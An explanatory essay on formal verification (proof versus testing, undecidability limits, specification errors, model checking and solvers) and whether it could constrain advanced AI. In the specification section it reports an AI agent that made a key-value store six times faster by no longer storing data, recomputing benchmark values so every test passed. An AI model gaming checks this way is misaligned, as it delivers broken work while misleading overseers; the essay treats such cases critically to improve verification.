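# Formal verification of software and hardware, and whether it could constrain advanced AI

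## What a proof about a computer system says

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or refute that a computing system has a stated property. Engineers apply it to processors, compilers, cryptographic libraries, metro control systems and operating systems, mostly where a fault would be expensive or deadly. More recently, some researchers have proposed it as a way to keep advanced AI under control. The manifesto *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so proof is the strongest tool people have for controlling one. The strength of that argument depends on what a proof about a machine establishes.

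Every verification result involves a system model, a specification and a proof. The system model describes the program, chip or surroundings mathematically, including which states are possible and which steps lead from one state to the next. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the system must or must not do. The proof, usually checked by a computer, shows that every behaviour of the model satisfies the specification under certain assumptions. For a sorting routine, the model might be the program text plus the rules of the programming language. The assumption would be that the input is a list of integers, and the specification would require the output to hold the same integers in ascending order.

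### Testing and proof

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas testing can usually cover only some of them. For example, a function of two 64-bit integers has 2^64 possible values for each integer, so there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer running a billion billion tests per second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, written around 1970, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same calculation for a real circuit. A machine at his university could multiply two 27-bit integers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At a few tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right.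 He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

Testing can prove a function correct if it has finitely many possible inputs and someone tries them all, as Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. This is practical for a function of one 32-bit integer, which has 4.3 billion possible inputs, but soon becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows.

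Dijkstra's solution was to examine how a program works, which makes it possible to reason about many cases at once. The standard tool for reasoning about loops is an invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. An argument about one pass then covers any number of passes.

### Binary search: a good proof of a faulty program

Binary search finds a value, the key, in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where it could be:

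```
low = 0;  high = length - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2        (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < key:       low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
return "not found"
```

The textbook proof uses the invariant that if the key is in the array, it lies between positions low and high. This is true at the start, when the range is the whole array. The midpoint of a range lies inside the range. If the element there is smaller than the key, so is everything before it, and the program can discard the lower part. If the element is larger, the program can discard the upper part for the same reason. Each pass shrinks the range by at least one position, so the loop must end. Every step of the proof is correct for mathematical integers.

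Computers usually store integers in a fixed number of bits. In Java, an ordinary integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose the search has reached low = 1,200,000,000 and high = 1,300,000,000. Their sum, 2,500,000,000, is too large, so it wraps round to −1,794,967,296. Half of that is −897,483,648, and the program crashes when it uses this negative number as an array position.

Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the fault was in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. It was also in the version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known textbook of 1986. The fault shows up only in arrays of about a billion elements or more. The repair is to compute low + (high − low)/2, which never exceeds high. Bloch also offered a variant for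 C, but a reader later pointed out that it too rested on a wrong assumption about the machine's arithmetic, because it relied on an overflow whose result the C standard leaves undefined.

Bloch concludes that programmers must test as well as prove. This is sound advice, but an odd lesson to draw from this case, because testing had missed the fault too. A test that exposed it would have needed a billion-element array, which Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s. The textbook proof was correct only for a machine whose integers cannot overflow. A proof about 32-bit arithmetic would have exposed the fault without any array, because the step "the midpoint lies inside the range" fails there.

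The British computer scientist Tony Hoare had already dealt with this point in the founding paper of program proof, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He distinguished three things a computer might do when a result is too large: stop, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap round. He gave a separate axiom for each, and warned that a proof from one of them holds only on machines that obey it. Binary search crashes with wrap-around, as above, but on a machine that returned the largest number it would loop for ever. The midpoint in the example would be 1,073,741,823, which is below the range, so the program would reset low to the next position and compute the same midpoint again.

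### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A verification method is sound if everything it declares proved is true in the model, and complete if it can prove everything that is true in the model. An unsound method can pass a faulty program, and an incomplete one can reject a good program. The type systems of programming languages, which reject nonsensical operations before a program runs, are sound but incomplete. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of a function that applies its argument to itself, which ordinary type systems reject even though it does nothing wrong. Verification engineers mostly accept incompleteness because a false alarm wastes some time, while a missed fault may do far more harm. Many commercial bug-finders, however, give up some soundness to reduce false alarms.

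Soundness concerns only the step from model to conclusion. Bentley's reasoning was sound, but part of the trusted base failed. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to show that the real system works as intended: the specification, the system model, the proof checker, and any unverified tools or hardware. A specification may describe the wrong behavior, and proof checkers have had bugs. Hoare thought that proofs could in time cover the compiler and the logic of the circuits as well as the program, leaving confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", provided that someone could first state the user's intentions rigorously. Later projects have greatly shrunk the trusted base, but none has eliminated it.

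### Why no verifier can settle every program

No verifier can take any program and any specification and always return a correct yes or no. Such a verifier could determine whether any program eventually stops on a given input, and in 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input. This is called the halting problem. If a procedure H could solve it, we could write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. G would then loop for ever if H answered "stops", and stop if H answered "runs for ever". Given its own text, G would do the opposite of what H answered, so H would be wrong about G.

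Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the 1950s to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. One such property is printing a 7 at some point. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, one can build a new program that runs M on w with its output suppressed and, if M stops, prints a 7. The new program prints a 7 exactly when M stops on w, so a verifier that could decide for every program whether it ever prints a 7 would solve the halting problem.

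The difficulty arises even with ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a few lines of code that go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform a forbidden action if they reach one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since the eighteenth century, is true. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) comes with a single C program that takes a polynomial equation as input and searches for a whole-number solution. No analyser can correctly predict, for every equation, whether the search will end.

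If a program breaks a rule of the form "never do X", running it for long enough will reveal the violation. But no amount of running can show that a program will never break the rule, and every system of checkable evidence misses some programs that never break it.

Real computers have finite memory. With m bits there are at most 2^m states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until a state repeats. Pérez-Acle shows that this helps little. Suppose every program is limited to T steps, and one program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. Any verdict that arrives before the limit is wrong, so a checker that is right about every program must spend about as long on this one as it would take to run it. This problem was rare in simulations on 2.2 million random programs, because it comes from programs built to cause it. That is reassuring for ordinary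 software, but less so in the paper's setting, where an AI agent writes the programs that a gatekeeper must judge.

### Building systems that can be verified

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem as one support for the conclusion in its title, but the theorem alone does not establish that conclusion. It rules out a procedure that works for all programs, though a particular program may still have a proof. Engineers rarely need to judge arbitrary programs, because they can write programs with the proof in mind and reject whatever they cannot prove.

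Dijkstra proposed long ago, in the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, to give up on methods for "arbitrary, given programs" and look instead for a class of "intellectually manageable programs". Some tools now restrict programmers to such a class. Rocq, a system for writing and checking proofs, accepts a recursive function only if the form of its definition guarantees that it stops. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) notes that some termination checkers succeed in many cases even on ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro would often rather create code and its proof together than write the code first and look for a proof afterwards.

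In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make the same reply for AI. They emphasize that the undecidability result is about arbitrary systems. If a system is built from a finite set of components with a proven property, using only operations that preserve that property, then the system has it too. The logic is sound, but finding such operations is hard because many properties can be lost when components are combined. For example, two routines that each fit in memory may not fit together.

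The reply also assumes that somebody designs the system's inner workings, but nobody designs the learned parts of a neural network. Melo and colleagues observe that an ordinary feed-forward network always finishes, and that one could check all 2^L cases for an input of L bits, so undecidability is not the obstacle. But for an image or a page of text, 2^L is far larger than the 2^128 of the earlier example, and the network lacks the kind of structure that lets one argument cover many cases.

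### From Turing's flowchart to today's tools

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces program proof to three papers. In the earliest, presented in 1949, Turing discussed a routine that computes factorials by repeated addition. He proposed that the programmer write down "definite assertions" that a checker could go through one at a time, together with a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) credits Robert Floyd with the first fully formal method, in 1967. Floyd attached logical formulas to points in a flowchart, including at least one point in every loop, and gave rules for carrying a formula past each statement. Two years later, Hoare adapted the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text. His notation, now written {P} S {Q}, means that if P is true before program S runs, and S finishes, then Q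 is true afterwards. His worked example was a twelve-line proof of a program that divides by repeated subtraction.

Hoare expected program proofs to remain rare until much more powerful techniques existed, and those took decades to develop. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. In the early 1980s teams in the United States and France independently invented model checking, in which a program automatically explores every state of a system model. By about 2000 chip designers routinely used solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. SMT solvers extend this to formulas with arithmetic and arrays. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and later Lean, in which people write proofs for a machine to check, also became strong enough for whole systems. By the end of the 2000s researchers had used proof assistants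 to verify a C compiler, CompCert, and an operating-system kernel, seL4.

Current methods differ mainly in how much human work they require and how much a positive result establishes. The table includes testing for comparison.

| Method | What people supply | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Inputs and expected results | Correct behaviour on the inputs tried |
| Type checking and sound static analysis | The program, sometimes with annotations | No errors of certain kinds in any run; false alarms are common |
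| Bounded model checking | A model and a property | No violation within a fixed number of steps |
| Full model checking | A model, usually finite, and a property | The property holds in every behaviour of the model |
| Program verifiers based on SMT solvers | A specification and, usually, loop invariants | The program meets its specification on all permitted inputs |
| Proof assistants | A specification and much of the argument | Almost any property that mathematics can express |
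| Statistical model checking | A simulator and a tolerated error | An estimated probability, with a stated confidence |

Large projects mix these methods. A team working in a proof assistant typically uses a solver for the routine steps and works by hand on the steps the solver fails to prove.

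## Stating what the system must do

In the binary search case the specification was right and the model of the machine was wrong. The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make. Suppose a sorting routine takes a list called `in` and returns a list called `out`. The obvious requirement is that the output is in order:

```
out[i] ≤ out[j]   whenever i < j
```

A routine that always returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Adding "the output has the same length as the input" still allows a list of zeros. Adding "and contains the same values" rules out the zeros, but a routine could still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3]. The output has to be a permutation of the input, so that every value occurs equally often in both:

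```
count(v, out) = count(v, in)   for every value v
```

For integers, only one list satisfies both formulas. For records sorted by surname there may be several, because two people called Smith can come out in either order. Some programs depend on records with the same surname staying in their original order, and requiring that would take a third formula. None of these formulas limits the time or memory the routine may use.

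### Four kinds of specification

The sorting formulas form a postcondition, which the routine must make true by the time it finishes. A precondition is what the caller must guarantee beforehand; for binary search, it is that the array is sorted. In Hoare's notation the whole specification is:

```
{in is a list of integers}  sort  {out is ordered and is a permutation of in}
```

A separate proof must show that the routine finishes. A postcondition can also link two programs. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program proved to satisfy decompress(compress(x)) = x for all data x. This one-line guarantee is strong, but a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. Lorica notes that a program with such a proof could still have security holes or perform badly.

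Traffic lights and servers are meant to run indefinitely, so they have no final output to describe. Temporal logic suits them better, with □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually":

```
□ ¬(green_north ∧ green_east)        the two directions never have green together
□ (waiting_north → ◇ green_north)    a car that waits eventually gets a green light
```

The first formula is a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Lights that stay red for ever satisfy it, but they violate the second formula, which is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. A violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, but no finite observation can refute a liveness property, since the light might still turn green later. Because a liveness property sets no limit on the delay, engineers often add a deadline. "Green within 90 seconds" is a safety property. Other temporal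 specifications bound the probability of a failure.

For a complicated system, a list of separate properties grows long and easily misses one. Refinement replaces the list with a simple abstract machine, and the proof shows that the real system does nothing the abstract machine could not do:

```
behaviors(detailed system) ⊆ behaviors(abstract machine)
```

The usual proof defines a function f that maps each detailed state to an abstract one. It then shows that every detailed step from s to s′ either matches an abstract step from f(s) to f(s′) or leaves the abstract state unchanged. For a database copied across five servers, the abstract machine might be a single server handling one request at a time. Most messages between the servers would leave the abstract state unchanged. A system that never does anything could pass this test, so liveness again needs its own proof.

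Secrecy needs a different kind of formula, because it is impossible to judge from one run. If a program prints 0, that run alone cannot show whether the 0 depended on a password. Information-flow properties therefore compare pairs of runs. The best known is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982:

```
for all runs r and s:   public_input(r) = public_input(s)  →  public_output(r) = public_output(s)
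```

Under this formula, changing the secrets must not change anything an outsider sees. An ordinary login prompt breaks this rule because it reveals whether a guess was right, so practical specifications list the leaks they permit. The formula also rules out any machine whose visible output can vary when its inputs are the same. A weaker version for such machines requires only that every output possible with one secret be possible with any other, but refining the abstract machine into a concrete program can destroy that guarantee. For example, if the abstract machine may print either 0 or 1, a program that always prints a secret bit is a valid refinement of it.

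### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like one. Chapar is a database spread over several servers and makes the weaker guarantee that nobody sees an effect before its cause. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and built a fuzzer that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced false operating-system errors. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others.

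They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. Three were in the tools around the verifier and two were in specifications. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the distributed protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. A sample of 555 bug reports from a single year for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because those systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the proofs seem to have kept bugs out of the protocols they covered.

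The shim bugs came from false assumptions. Verdi's server relied on one network read returning a whole request, and it failed when a request arrived in pieces. Verdi also erased its old copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data. Chapar could apply a duplicated packet twice, which let an old value overwrite a newer one. Its developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but Chapar sent its updates over UDP, which can lose and duplicate packets.

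Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The Verdi and Chapar proofs were meant to cover only safety properties, which a stopped server usually doesn't violate.

### How a specification can be wrong

In one of the two specification bugs, IronFleet's specification was too weak. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and the server must recognize the repeat, or a request to add one will add two. IronFleet's code checked for repeats, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the altered system still passed verification. The developers confirmed the omission but did not consider it a bug. They had known about it and thought the application could remove duplicates itself. Their reply is reasonable, but someone building on IronFleet could easily have assumed that the specification guaranteed protection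 against duplicates.

The other was vacuously true, meaning that no behavior could violate it. In a sample program for Chapar, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second user reads the post and, if it contains that word, fetches the photo. The program should then have checked that the photo was there, but it checked that the post was not empty, which had to be true because the post contained "Uploaded".

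Contradictory assumptions make a specification vacuous too, because anything follows from a contradiction. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. An AI translator received a deliberately false claim, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. It wrote a Lean theorem in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. The software equivalent is a precondition that no caller can meet, so the routine satisfies its specification whatever it does.

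A specification may also omit something important. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under names. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark generated its values from a starting number by a predictable rule, so the agent's program kept that number and recomputed each value when asked for it. The researchers had not written down that a store must keep whatever its clients supply, and they think few people would.

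Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two faults here. The "requirement gap" was the difference between what people wanted and what they wrote down, and the "model gap" was the difference between the test data and real data. Unpredictable test values would have caught this shortcut, but the requirement would still have been missing. A formal proof would not have helped, because the program met the stated requirements for the values the benchmark used.

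Requirements can also be ambiguous, conflict with each other or go out of date. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that a specification captures everything people want from a system in an open, changing world. People often discover what they want only when they see the system at work. For example, a company might realize that large refunds need human approval only after an AI agent pays a four-figure one. For an 8-bit adder, "output (x + y) mod 256" can cover everything anyone wants to prove about its arithmetic, but a requirement to avoid harm or follow an ethical rule is much harder to specify completely.

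### From ordinary language to logic

People usually begin with a description in words, and somebody has to translate it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how this can go wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the two sides are equal. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it can pass. This makes the mistake less dangerous than the one about 3^x = 5, where the proof succeeds.

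A Lean expert would spot the missing condition at once, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked them all, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against ones that would make it easier to prove.

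AI systems now do much of this translation, known as autoformalization. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. A program cannot simply compare the translation with the original because, as *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) points out, ordinary language has no formal definition. Some sentences also have more than one faithful translation.

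In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. For a polynomial p in the list, the textbook defines m as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then m does not exist, and a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark.

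The translator therefore has to find out whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. This is harder than the halting problem. Someone who could solve the halting problem could settle any single n by asking whether a search for a solution ever stops. But if every n has a solution, checking them one by one would never end. Bastounis and colleagues show that no general method avoids this difficulty when k is nine or more.

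Trying translations until Lean accepts one does not help either, because Lean can accept a translation that misstates the original. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution (n, 0) for every n, so the set whose smallest member would be m is empty, and m does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore sets m = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a fact about the number 1.

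As with Rice's theorem, particular cases can still be solved. An engineer can ask the author what a sentence means, or require a proof that m exists before anyone uses m.

The result also gives no reason to doubt theorems that Lean has checked. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time exists both as a paper and as Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code proves the theorem. But one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, so the Lean proof does not confirm that step of the written argument.

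### Testing a specification

The easiest test is to look for counterexamples. A program that tries small numbers refutes the faulty Fermat statement immediately. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) combines language models with fuzz testing, which tries large numbers of generated inputs, to improve translations. But a search like this can't find a counterexample to the theorem about 3^x = 5, because no x satisfies its assumption. So it also helps to look for an example that satisfies the assumptions.

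A specification can be tested for weakness by damaging the program and checking whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables pieces of code at random and reruns the verifier. In three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to remove the protection against repeated requests without failing verification. The method can reveal a requirement missing from the specification only if the code already meets it. If the programmer also forgot the requirement, the tool has no relevant code to disable.

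Some specifications are executable, so people can run them on examples and check whether the results look right. A slow but simple sorting program can serve as the specification for a fast one. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running an executable model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This comparison misses faults on inputs that nobody generated and mistakes that both versions share. Many specifications are not executable, including the requirement that a light eventually turns green.

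Another way to check a specification is to prove consequences that should follow from it. For example, a specification for bank transfers should imply that the total amount of money stays the same. Fonseca and colleagues used the same approach to expose an unwanted consequence, combining IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proving that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. This method misses any consequence that nobody thinks of. Every desired consequence can also be proved from a contradictory specification, so it makes sense to try proving something absurd, such as 0 = 1.

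Independent reviewers may notice what the author overlooked. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that a person approve the specification and that the AI agent writing the code not see the material used to check it. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that reviewers look for programs that satisfy the specification but defeat its purpose, such as a sorting program that always returns an empty list. They doubt that adding more AI reviewers is enough, since reviewers working from the same documents can miss the same things. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models judging AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

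*Symbolic Informalization* suggests using fixed rules to translate formulas back into ordinary language, which would let more people review them. Reviewers would still have to notice anything missing from the specification. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend releasing software to a few users first and monitoring it as it runs. For the key-value store, a monitor could compare each value the store returns with the one the client wrote.

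## Exploring every state automatically: model checking and solvers

A model checker can automatically check a system model against a specification. This is most useful for systems in which several things happen at once, because people are poor at imagining every order in which events could occur.

### A lock that lets two processes in

Suppose two processes, A and B, share some data that only one of them may change at a time. A lock is supposed to ensure this. Each process repeats the following code, and the flag starts at 0:

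```
test:    if flag = 0, go to set; otherwise stay at test
set:     flag := 1; go to inside
inside:  use the shared data; then flag := 0 and go to test
```

A state of this system consists of A's position, B's position and the value of the flag, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. A transition is one step by one process. The property is that the two are never inside together:

```
□ ¬(A_inside ∧ B_inside)
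```

The search begins with the initial state, adds every state that one step can reach, then every new state one step further on, and so on. For each new state it records the state it came from. In the lock, the fourth round of the search reaches a state with both processes inside. Following the records back to the start gives a counterexample trace:

| Step | A | B | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | test | test | 0 |
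| A finds the flag at 0 | set | test | 0 |
| B finds the flag at 0 | set | set | 0 |
| A sets the flag | inside | set | 1 |
| B sets the flag | inside | inside | 1 |

B ran after A checked the flag but before A set it. On a real machine that gap might last a few billionths of a second, so a test could run the code millions of times without B ever running during it.

Most processors have an instruction that tests and sets a flag atomically, meaning that no other process can act in between. With it, the code becomes:

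```
enter:   in one step: if flag = 0, then flag := 1 and go to inside; otherwise stay at enter
inside:  use the shared data; then flag := 0 and go to enter
```

Now the search finds only three states: nobody inside with the flag at 0, A inside with the flag at 1, and B inside with the flag at 1. Every step from these states leads to one of the same three, so the search ends, and the property holds in runs of any length.

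The repaired lock still violates the liveness property that a waiting process eventually gets in. A can leave and re-enter before B's next attempt every time, so the counterexample is a loop that the system can repeat forever. Guaranteeing B regular turns would not help, because A could be inside at every one of them.

An early model checker called EMC gave no trace showing how a property failed, but a successor added traces in 1984. Some people now use model checking just for the traces, according to Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009).

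### State explosion

Ten components with ten states each have 10^10 combinations, which a checker that handles a million states per second would take almost three hours to check. Twenty such components have 10^20 combinations, which would take the same checker about three million years. Data adds to the problem, because a single 64-bit counter has 2^64 states. Checking time is proportional to the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of components. Clarke and colleagues note that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. The remedies all depend on some regularity in real systems.

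**Decision diagrams.** A short formula can describe a huge set of states. For example, "the flag is 0" covers half of all combinations, however many other variables there are. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, stored such formulas as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the variables, always in the same order, with identical parts merged. The checker computes the successors of a whole set in one operation and repeats this until the set stops growing. Each set has exactly one diagram for a given order of the variables, so the checker can tell immediately when the set has stopped growing. The method handled models with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements reached 10^120.

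The result is as strong as if the checker had visited the states one by one, but the memory it needs is hard to predict. For the formula (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ … with twenty pairs, the diagram has 40 questions if each a is next to its b in the variable order, but about two million if all the a's come before all the b's. Some functions need a huge diagram in any order. One example is the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers, whose diagram always grows exponentially with n, which makes multiplication circuits hard to check this way.

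Ten processes that each take one private step can do so in 3,628,800 orders, passing through 1,024 states in total. Because every order ends in the same state, **partial-order reduction** lets a checker follow only one of them, through 11 states. The guarantee still holds if the steps are independent and the property does not depend on their order or on the intermediate states. In the faulty lock, A's setting of the flag and B's test of it are not independent, and a checker that treated them as independent could miss the bug. Burch and colleagues point out that the method does not help when all components move together on one clock, as in many circuits.

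**Abstraction refined by counterexamples.** A checker can also leave out part of the system. Suppose it drops the flag from the repaired lock. Each process can then enter at any time, so the simplified model is an over-approximation, containing every real behavior and some impossible ones. A search finds a violation in which A enters and then B enters. The checker replays this trace on the full model, where B's step is impossible because the flag is 1. The alarm was false, and the step that failed shows that the flag matters. The checker puts the flag back, searches again, and finds no violation.

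This method saves work because most of the variables removed from the model of a large program never need to be restored. If a property holds for every run of the abstract model, it also holds for every run of the real system. Properties about what is possible, such as "the system can always be restarted", do not carry over, because the restart might exist only in the abstract model. For programs with infinitely many states, the cycle of refinement may never end. Microsoft's SLAM project used this technique to check software.

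### How a SAT solver searches

Other remedies hand the work to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Its input is usually a list of clauses, and each clause needs at least one of its alternatives to be true:

```
1.  ¬x ∨ y
2.  ¬x ∨ z
3.  ¬y ∨ ¬z
4.  x ∨ w
```

No clause forces a value at the start, so the solver picks one, say x = true. Clause 1 then forces y to be true and clause 2 forces z to be true, but clause 3 is false when both are true. The solver traces this conflict back to x = true, which alone forced both values. It therefore adds a fifth clause, ¬x, withdraws its choice and sets x to false. Clause 4 then forces w to be true, and setting y and z to false completes a solution.

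The added clause makes this better than trial and error. If the solver had chosen values for ten other variables before it came to x, the conflict would have had the same cause, and the clause ¬x would rule out x = true under all 1,024 combinations of those ten. If a formula has no solution, the solver eventually reaches a conflict that doesn't depend on any of its choices, which proves that no solution exists. A solver can therefore prove that a statement always holds by showing that its negation has no solution.

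Every known algorithm for this problem takes exponential time on some formulas. Solvers are often much faster on the formulas that engineers produce, and theory only partly explains why.

### Searching to a bound, or for an invariant

Bounded model checking turns a question about runs into a formula. It gives each moment its own copy of the state variables, s₀ to sₖ, and asks for values that satisfy:

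```
Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ)
```

For the faulty lock, this has no solution when k is 1, 2 or 3. When k is 4, the solver returns a trace like the one in the table. An engineer who stopped at three steps would have missed the fault.

Accepting this limit makes it possible to check very large designs. Clarke and colleagues mention a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells and 9,499 inputs. Its formula had four million variables and twelve million clauses, and the search found the shortest path to a bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. A bounded search can become a full proof if k is at least the system's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between states. The repaired lock has a diameter of two, but the diameter of a large circuit is usually too hard to compute.

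The algorithm IC3 avoids long formulas and looks for an invariant. This takes some work, even for the repaired lock. "A and B are never both inside" is true there, but some steps the formula allows do not preserve it. The condition permits a state in which A is inside and the flag is 0, and from that state B could enter. The state never occurs, but the proof has to rule it out. We can add the condition "if a process is inside, the flag is 1". This also fails by itself, because if both processes were inside, A could leave and reset the flag with B still there. But the two conditions together form an invariant, because both hold at the start and every step preserves the pair.

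*Understanding IC3* (Bradley, 2012) explains how the algorithm finds such conditions. It keeps a series of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. Each Fᵢ contains every state reachable in at most i steps and may contain others. When some state in Fₖ could lead to a violation in one step, the algorithm looks for a condition that excludes that state, preferably along with many similar ones, and uses it to tighten the sets. If the solver finds another state that prevents this exclusion, the algorithm tries to exclude that state first. When two neighboring sets become equal, no step leads out of them, and the proof covers runs of any length.

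IC3 thus gives the guarantee that a bounded search lacks, using many small queries and little memory. It will eventually finish on any finite system, though it may take too long to be practical. Bradley acknowledges that bounded checking often finds bugs faster, but reports that IC3 has found deep bugs in industry that other formal techniques could not find.

### Adding arithmetic

Programs use numbers and arrays, which are clumsy to express in true-or-false variables. An SMT solver combines the search above with procedures for particular theories, such as arithmetic. Consider this formula about integers:

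```
(x ≥ 5 ∨ y ≥ 5) ∧ (x + y ≤ 6) ∧ (y ≥ 2)
```

The search part treats each inequality as a single true-or-false variable. The last two have to be true. Suppose the search part also makes x ≥ 5 true. The arithmetic part then finds that the three can't all be true, because x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 2 give x + y ≥ 7. The solver adds a clause that forbids this combination, so x ≥ 5 becomes false and y ≥ 5 must be true. The arithmetic part finds that these new choices are consistent, for example with x = 0 and y = 5.

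A solver's result depends heavily on the theory it uses. Suppose an engineer uses one to check whether the midpoint in the faulty binary search can ever lie below low. The solver finds no such case among mathematical integers, but with 32-bit integers it returns a pair of positions that triggers the overflow. For some theories, including multiplication of unbounded integers, no algorithm can decide every formula. A solver may then return "unknown" or run until someone stops it, and in either case the engineer learns nothing about the program. Even so, SMT solvers handle routine work in most program verifiers, and researchers have adapted these solvers to neural networks.

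### Model checking at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, have used model checking since 2011. They began with TLA+, a specification language created by Leslie Lamport, and its model checker, TLC. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. To win over colleagues, the engineers avoided the word "verification" and called a specification "exhaustively testable pseudo-code".

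Their best-known case is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers. Tim Rath, who designed the copying mechanism, had already tested it on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, TLC found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest sequence that triggered the bug had 35 steps, and nobody had caught it in design reviews, code reviews or testing.

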